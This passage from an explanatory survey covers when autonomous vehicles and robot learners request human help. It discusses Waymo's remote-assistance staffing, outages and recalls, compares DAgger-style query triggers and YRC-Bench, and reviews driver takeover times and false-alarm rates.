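The requests are robot-gated because the car starts each one, but the helpers who answer cannot steer or brake, so they do not take over the driving. The closest Waymo comes to a takeover is a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road, which lets a specially trained helper prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

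A person who only advises the car doesn't have to start steering in a scene they have just seen, which is the hardest part of a takeover. But the car has to stay safe by itself until the answer comes. Waymo says that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions, which the software has to do alone.

Waymo has not published what triggers its software's requests for help. The trigger could be disagreement in an ensemble, a trained classifier, fixed rules for certain situations or a mixture of these, so nobody outside the company can attribute its cars' behavior to any method from the research papers. Waymo logs every exchange for audits, but the company does not say in its letter whether the helpers' answers also become training data, as they would in DAgger.

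### Staffing, delays and request rates

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in the Philippines.

With 70 people on duty at all times, the helpers work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides. Even if the helpers were never idle, each ride could receive at most about 106 seconds of human attention on average. The true figure must be lower, because the 70 include a team that also deals with collisions, the police and towing. A ride could still include a few short questions, but the helpers could not come close to supervising every ride continuously.

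The median one-way signal time is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Getting an answer to a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of that time must therefore be spent assigning the request and waiting for a person to understand the scene. Moving all the helpers to the United States would save only about a fifth of a second on the round trip. Waymo gave no worst case. If an answer took five seconds, a car at 65 miles per hour would travel about 145 metres before receiving it.

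Waymo and the six other companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned all keep their request rates confidential, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo says only that its requests per mile have fallen, and it reasonably argues that the raw number means little when the software resolves most requests itself. But the senator also asked how often a human answer changes the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. Without such figures, a falling request rate could mean that the software has become more capable or that its threshold for asking has risen.

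The companies disclosed more about what helpers may do and how long signals take.

| Company | Can a helper drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

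Tesla's arrangement is the closest to a takeover as researchers use the term, although a helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats long delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies more to Tesla than to the companies whose helpers only give advice. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit on delays in giving advice.

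### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars crowded the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

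Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but it sometimes asks a helper to confirm its choice before the car crosses. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of the service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion. When the city urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

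By this account, the cars already had a workable plan for a dark traffic light, and the disruption came from waiting for someone to approve it. Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many blocked a street, so outsiders cannot check how much of the disruption the backlog explains.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if helpers handle each car separately. Fleet-DAgger's priority scores would have the same weakness, since they rank robots by their own state and not by how many others they are blocking.

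Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also said it would improve its emergency plans and update its training for police and fire crews. One message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate requests for help, but this works only when engineers have foreseen the cause and can detect it. It also removes some human checks at junctions where traffic is already disordered. Waymo has not reported whether its cars make more mistakes at dark signals without those checks.

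### Why requests arrive together

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a shared cause can overwhelm the helpers. The average number of people busy is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

If 1,000 cars each make 2 requests an hour and each request takes a helper 30 seconds, about 17 helpers are busy on average. At 20 requests per car per hour, about 167 are busy.

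On an ordinary day, requests for help are mostly independent of one another. One car may meet a badly parked van while another has a bag left on its back seat. A modest reserve of staff can therefore cover chance variation in the number of requests. With 25 helpers on duty, more than 25 requests would be open at once only about 2% of the time. A larger fleet needs a proportionally smaller reserve, because independent requests average out.

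Now suppose that the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car needs help after every three minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer. The 25 helpers can answer 50 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. Each car drives for 3 of those minutes and stands still for the other 17, so about 850 cars are stopped in the street at any moment. Waymo's cars would do better because they handle most such situations without help, but Waymo still couldn't rely on requests averaging out across the fleet when every car faces the same problem.

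Hiring enough people for the busiest hour would leave about 150 of them idle the rest of the time. Zoox described a cheaper precaution in its reply to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It tracks how busy its helpers are and, if they are overstretched, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Running fewer cars reduces new requests, but the cars already in traffic still need answers. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no helper responds, for example by pulling off the freeway, but a car at a crowded junction where the traffic lights are out may have nowhere to pull over.

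### Construction zones and the June 2026 recall

A car that drives on when it should have asked never appears in a queue. The clearest record of this failure is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 listed events on freeways:

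- In Phoenix, there were six events on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into construction zones.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones on 18 May and entered lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo attributes the second group to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A trigger based on unfamiliarity could miss either failure. Software that did not recognise the zone may have had no reason to be uncertain, much like the five networks that all follow the old white line, while software that recognised the zone but ranked another danger higher had the wrong priorities. Waymo does not say in the filing which cause applied to which car, so the filing cannot be used to estimate how often a better uncertainty signal would have helped.

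The report also does not establish whether any of the 13 cars asked for help, or what a helper answered. It mentions remote assistance only in its description of the remedy. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a zone. Waymo added the reference to remote assistance to this description in the amended filing of 2 July. NHTSA dates the first version to 17 June. As described, the extra help is for getting a car out of a zone. Slowing down may do more for prevention, because it gives the software and any helper more time before the car reaches the workers.

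A large fleet gives little protection against a shared mistake. The seven Bay Area cars ran the same generation of software and made the same kind of error on the same day. Seven human drivers would have been less alike, and one who saw the car ahead enter a closed lane might have stayed out.

A car can detect a hazard and still respond to it wrongly. Waymo had recalled its cars in May because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

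### The November recalls and California's freeway ban

Waymo finished updating its cars at the end of June, but they entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds from the recall notice that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three incidents on 9 November came after this update, in lanes that cones marked as closed.

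These incidents were rare compared with the distance driven. At the February rate of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have covered about 21 million miles between 1 October and 6 November. But most of those miles were nowhere near a closed freeway lane. A more useful figure would be how often a car that met a closed lane drove into it, which Waymo has not published.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents behind the decision. The three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. In such a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).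 The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets as well. The halt to its freeway rides in California was the second in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, because the cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with new software when it filed. For closed lanes, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

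The DMV's stated reason for the ban is that Waymo's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Neither this reason nor the details reported from the recalls establishes whether a car asked for help, so the incidents can't be called failures of remote assistance. They do show that offering help on request was not enough to keep the cars out. An HG-DAgger supervisor watches the car for mistakes, but Waymo's helpers have no routine reason to look unless the software sends a request. After a shooting in Austin in March, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argued that remote supervision also has limits when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

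### When the helper is wrong

A car that asks for help at the right moment can still make a mistake if the answer is wrong. In one case, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this finding to dispute the companies' assurance that their software would reject dangerous advice.

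The case exposes a weakness in that safeguard. The software can reject a path that would hit a physical obstacle, such as a cyclist, because it can detect the obstacle itself. But if it asks a person about something it cannot judge, it may have little with which to check the reply, so the safeguard is likely to work worst on the question that prompted the request.

In the report, the senator asks whether the helper held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but does not establish either as the cause. Waymo's helpers in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and the company says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. It also says that a helper who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain.

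As far as the record shows, a separate problem with school buses did not depend on a helper. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release in August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly treated the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. The report describes a software error and does not mention remote assistance.

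One confirmed wrong answer is not enough to estimate how common wrong answers are, because neither the total number of wrong answers nor the number of answers given is public. The senator had asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined to answer, again citing confidentiality.

### Rules on remote assistance

As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. No common rule limited delays, set a minimum number of helpers per vehicle or required companies to publish request rates. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the practice.

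California has its own requirements, and Zoox says it trains its helpers in line with a section of the DMV's regulations. A voluntary industry guide from 2023 separates advice from remote driving and covers training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against this guide. Waymo says the auditors examined its training and daily operations and confirmed that its helpers advise and do not drive. Such an audit can reveal badly trained helpers, but it does not test whether the cars ask for help at the right moments.

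Regulators have so far dealt with that question only indirectly, through what the cars do on the road. A recall report must describe a defect and its remedy, and the June filing did so without stating whether any car had asked for help. The DMV can restrict a company's permit, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

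## How the setups and assumptions of these cases differ

A Waymo helper takes seconds to answer and cannot steer the car, whereas SafeDAgger's scripted expert takes over within a thirtieth of a second. A request rule that works with the scripted expert may be useless with the helper, so readers can't simply rank results from different cases against each other.

| Case | Expert | What a query obtains | When | Trigger | How the threshold is set | How cost is counted |
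|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Program | Control | Training and use | Predicted discrepancy | By hand, from the distribution of errors | Labelled images |
| EnsembleDAgger | Formula or trained policy | Control | Training | Doubt or true discrepancy | By hand | Not counted |
| UAIL | Person | Control | Training | Spread and change of dropout samples | Fixed value | Infractions and drivers' ranking of effort |
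| HG-DAgger | Person who watches | Control | Training | The person's judgement | Average of late takeovers, only to assess the learner | Expert labels |
| AIM | Trained policy | Control | Training | Predicted takeover | 5% of stored states lie above it | Steps the expert drives or watches |
| AdaRIP | Program | A plan | Use | Variance of the plan's scores | Accepted share of missed dangers | Demonstrations |
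| ThriftyDAgger | Person | Control | Training and use | Doubt or risk | Query budget | Takeovers, expert actions and switching time |
| Diff-DAgger | Program or trained policy, person on real robot | Control until the task ends | Training | Denoising loss | Percentile of training losses | Demonstrations |
| Reward-DAgger | Larger robot policy, person on real robot | Control until the attempt ends | Training | Falling or stalled progress | Search on runs with known outcomes | Share of runs with a takeover |
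| KnowNo | Person | A choice between options | Use | More than one plausible option | Accepted error rate | Share of steps or tasks with a question |
| ConformalDAgger | Program, person on real robot | Control | Use, with retraining | Width of the interval | Margins from recent errors, width limit by hand | Share of steps by the expert |
| Proofs about mentors | Ideal mentor | One action | Use | Distance from similar answers, or models that differ | From the length of the drive, or a chosen level of caution | Number of queries |
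| Waymo | Trained helper in an office | Advice | Use | Not published | Not published | Requests per mile, kept confidential |

Only ThriftyDAgger's measure of cost includes the time a person needs to switch from one task to another.

### Labels, takeovers and choices

Two methods can rank in opposite orders depending on whether requests or expert actions are counted, as ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger did in the peg task. Labels, takeovers and choices also teach the learner different things. A label leaves the learner in control, so its own behaviour produces the next state, as DAgger's guarantee requires. A takeover prevents a crash and shows the learner how to recover, but the car then returns to states the expert would visit anyway. A choice between options, as in KnowNo, teaches the robot no new skill because it already knows how to carry out each option.

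Success rates that include expert takeovers are a poor measure of the learner's own skill. Testing the learner without help measures that skill but does not show whether it would ask for help in time.

Failing to ask for help loses a training example in a simulator but may kill someone on a road. The best rule for learning may therefore not be the safest. In Fleet-DAgger's cube task, for example, giving help at random produced the better learner.

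### Scripted experts and free queries

A scripted expert makes large experiments possible. EnsembleDAgger repeated every HalfCheetah setting 100 times, whereas ThriftyDAgger had only one training run per method on its peg task, where a person at a keyboard was the expert. The scripted tests have better statistics, but they leave out human delay, fatigue and habit. In MetaDrive, most learners did worse when human students taught them than when a trained policy did.

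Checking the true discrepancy at every step is easy when the expert is a program, but a human expert would have to keep driving to supply it. If asking for help carried no penalty and the expert were better than the learner, the best rule would be to ask at every step. The case for asking selectively therefore depends on how heavily each request is penalized, and a different penalty can reverse the ranking of two rules. Many of the studies in the table fix one query budget or one number of demonstrations, which is equivalent to testing at a single penalty.

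### An expert who sees more than the learner

Zhang and Cho's scripted expert reads the positions of other cars from the simulator, while the learner has only a camera. Suppose such an expert also knows whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked lorry. The expert brakes (1) in the half of encounters where someone is about to step out and drives on (0) in the other half, but the camera image is the same in both cases.

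A learner trained on squared error ends up at 0.5, which is partial braking and wrong both times. Its squared discrepancy is 0.25 in every encounter, however many labels it gets, so a discrepancy rule would trigger queries forever. But five networks with enough examples would all return about 0.5, so their variance would be close to zero and a doubt rule would never trigger a query.

More labels from this expert cannot fix the problem, because the learner lacks the information the expert bases them on. A human driver who couldn't see behind the lorry would slow down before reaching it, and the learner could copy that. The expert can see behind the lorry, so it never needs to show this caution. A test with such an expert can therefore make a trigger look bad when the demonstrations are at fault.

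A remote helper who receives camera images late may have less information about the scene than the car does, so a disagreement between them is weaker evidence that the car is wrong. Simulations in which the expert is always right do not cover this case.

### YRC-Bench: many request rules under one protocol

A fair comparison of triggers needs the same tasks, expert and range of penalties for asking the expert. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built for this purpose, first described in the February 2025 draft *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. YRC stands for "yield and request control". At every step, a request rule gives control to either the learner or the expert, so it also determines when a takeover ends.

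The engineer has to build the rule using only the trained learner and its training tasks, without any contact with the expert. This is stricter than most of the cases above, where the expert answers during training and the computer can adjust the rule to those answers.

The benchmark covers 19 environments: three MiniGrid mazes, eleven Procgen video games and five CLIPort tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test tasks differ from the training tasks. One maze grows from 5 by 5 squares to 8 by 8, the games switch to harder levels, and the arm must handle objects with new shapes and colours. In the mazes and games, the expert is a policy trained on the test tasks, and for the arm it is a hand-written program.

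The score subtracts a share α of the expert's average reward per step for each step the expert acts. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and a learner earns 6 points alone and 9 with 40 steps of help.

| Price α | Never ask | Ask for 40 steps | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Each rule for when to ask for help outperforms the others at one level of penalty for using the expert, so Danesh and colleagues test at six levels and combine the results into one score, the area under the curve. The penalty does not depend on how often control changes hands, so 40 separate one-step interruptions are penalized as much as one 40-step takeover.

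Most of the competing rules in the draft used either the learner's confidence in its chosen action, measured for example by the gap between its two most likely actions, or Deep SVDD, a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. Another rule triggered queries at random with an adjustable probability. The draft did not test an ensemble or a learned estimate of risk, so its results do not directly show how EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger would rank.

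To set a threshold without the expert, the engineer has to run a trial on the training tasks, with the trained learner acting as the expert and a deliberately weakened copy acting as the learner. The copy has half the training for the mazes and games, and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the arm. The engineer keeps the threshold that gives the best score in this trial.

In the draft's results, rules tuned in this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments, and a fixed rule, such as always asking or never asking, did better in the other five. The rehearsal also needs a rough estimate of how badly the learner will do on the test tasks, so that the copy can be about as weak. A carmaker would not have that estimate for roadworks that appear in no recording. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not find a suitable copy.

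The most successful methods each came first in only 3 of the 19 environments, and in several environments asking the expert at random with a tuned probability beat more elaborate rules.

Danesh and colleagues estimated how well an ideal rule could do by using reinforcement learning to train rules on the test tasks, with the expert present. They did not use people as the standard because people struggle to judge exactly when an artificial agent needs help. Training this way breaks the benchmark's conditions, and the resulting privileged rules only approximate the ideal.

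In the draft, ordinary rules came close to the privileged ones in two mazes and a climbing game, but scored much lower than them on the robot arm tasks. When the arm packed boxes, the weakest privileged rule scored 0.83, about 14% higher than the best ordinary rule's 0.73. On the other four arm tasks, the privileged rules scored higher by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

Better thresholds would not close most of this gap. Choosing them on the real test tasks instead of in the rehearsal made little difference in most environments, while replacing the rules with the privileged ones brought large gains in 10 of the 19. Danesh and colleagues conclude that comparing a single signal with a threshold is too simple, which is relevant to most triggers in this field. But the privileged rules also learned from the test tasks, so the experiment does not show that a more complex rule could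 do as well without that data.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the privileged rules did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the learner's internal features or outputs. This fits the earlier CoinRun result, where the learner's features seemed to have lost information about the coin.

### How long a driver needs

Most of the algorithms assume that the expert acts before the next step. If the expert takes three seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway covers 90 metres. A learner that makes ten decisions a second then has to choose 30 more actions in the situation it has just marked as too difficult.

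Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured take-over time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group and condition.

| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
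|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 76 m |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 108 m |

The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they are given more time, so these figures partly measure how rushed the drivers were.

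Some of the differences in the table could come from other features of the experiments. In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a handheld device, the device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A learner that improves asks for help less often, so its driver gets less practice. An experiment with many requests in one afternoon may therefore underestimate how long a driver would take to respond to a single request after months without one.

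The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. A driver who touches the brake may not have understood the scene. Zhang and colleagues note that fast reactions to short warnings sometimes involved dangerously hard braking or steering. They warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a later review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average time was 1.14 seconds, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times are shorter than most simulator results, but the review stresses that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Reviews differ on the effect of traffic. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*,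 which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, but in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared directly, drivers were about half a second slower in traffic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers holding phones take 3.6 seconds on average to respond to a warning, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 32% of these drivers would respond too late if warned four seconds ahead, compared with about 3% at seven seconds and about 0.3% at ten. The AdaRIP evaluation checked for a warning four seconds before a crash, which would be enough for an average driver but too short for many others.

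Some cars on the market give far less warning. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. The paper wrongly treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs for a safe takeover. That figure is the meta-analysis's average over very different conditions, and many drivers need more.

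Systems that allow the driver to look away need a longer warning. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds, or 300 metres at 30 metres per second. In the simulator described in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some drivers are allowed to sleep. The car gives them 30 seconds and then stops. It would cover 900 metres in that time at the same constant speed. Disagreement about the current camera image can't give that much notice of cones still out of sight, so the car needs a map, a message from the road authority or a way to stop safely by itself.

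If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, according to Liang and colleagues. They propose adjusting the warning's timing to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. A request rule would then have to look further ahead for a driver with a phone than for one with both hands on the wheel.

### False alarms per hour

Research papers often give false-alarm rates per decision or per attempt, but a driver notices how many false alarms occur per hour. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the trigger wrongly fires on 0.1% of them, and each alarm is a separate request, the driver gets 36 needless requests an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If each takes ten seconds of attention, together they take six minutes of every hour.

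Suppose the car needs help once in ten hours and the trigger always detects it. The driver then gets one necessary request and 360 needless ones over those ten hours. A driver who has learned that almost every request is needless may respond to the necessary one slowly or not at all. To limit needless requests to one an hour, the false-alarm rate per decision has to fall to about 0.003%.

Alarms often come in bursts because successive camera images are nearly the same. If an average burst covers 12 decisions and the car treats it as one request, the same rate of 0.1% per decision produces only 3 requests an hour. Estimating the number of interruptions therefore requires knowing the length of the bursts as well as the rate per decision.

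Waiting for two alarms in a row, a common remedy, also helps less when errors come in bursts. If errors were independent, it would cut needless requests from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours. With bursts of 12, nearly all the needless requests would remain.

The share of alarms that are correct can also mislead, because it depends on how common dangerous moments are in the test. If a trigger catches 94% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, 96% of its alarms are correct in a test with equal numbers of both. On a road where one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 0.2% are correct.

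A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. *Physical AI* makes the general point that fewer interventions can lower costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe. A low request rate is therefore good only if the rate of missed dangers is also low.

### What studies should report

Most of the figures needed for a comparison cost little to collect, since the computer already records who acts at each step. A study of a request rule should give:

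- the number of decisions per second, the hours of operation, the number of separate requests and the rule for merging alarms that come close together;
- the share of failures with no request beforehand, and the full range of warning times for the others;
- the number and length of takeovers, the number of expert actions and the time the expert spent watching, so that readers can apply their own price for an interruption;
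- who the expert was, what information the expert had, how long answers took, how often they were wrong and how well the expert did the task alone;
- the learner's success with and without help, compared with other methods at an equal number of expert actions;
- the data used to choose the threshold, and the results with stricter and looser settings;
- the number of independent training runs and the uncertainty in the results;
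- the result of asking equally often at random moments.

Comparing a method with random requests separates the value of good timing from the value of extra help. In CoinRun and several YRC-Bench environments, carefully timed requests did no better than random ones.

Researchers who use a scripted expert can also delay its answers. At ten decisions a second, a 30-step delay simulates a driver who needs three seconds to respond, and a 100-step delay simulates one who needs ten. Running the same test with no delay and with each of these delays would show how much a method's success depends on an immediate answer. Studies with people should report the first takeover time separately, because practice makes later takeovers faster.
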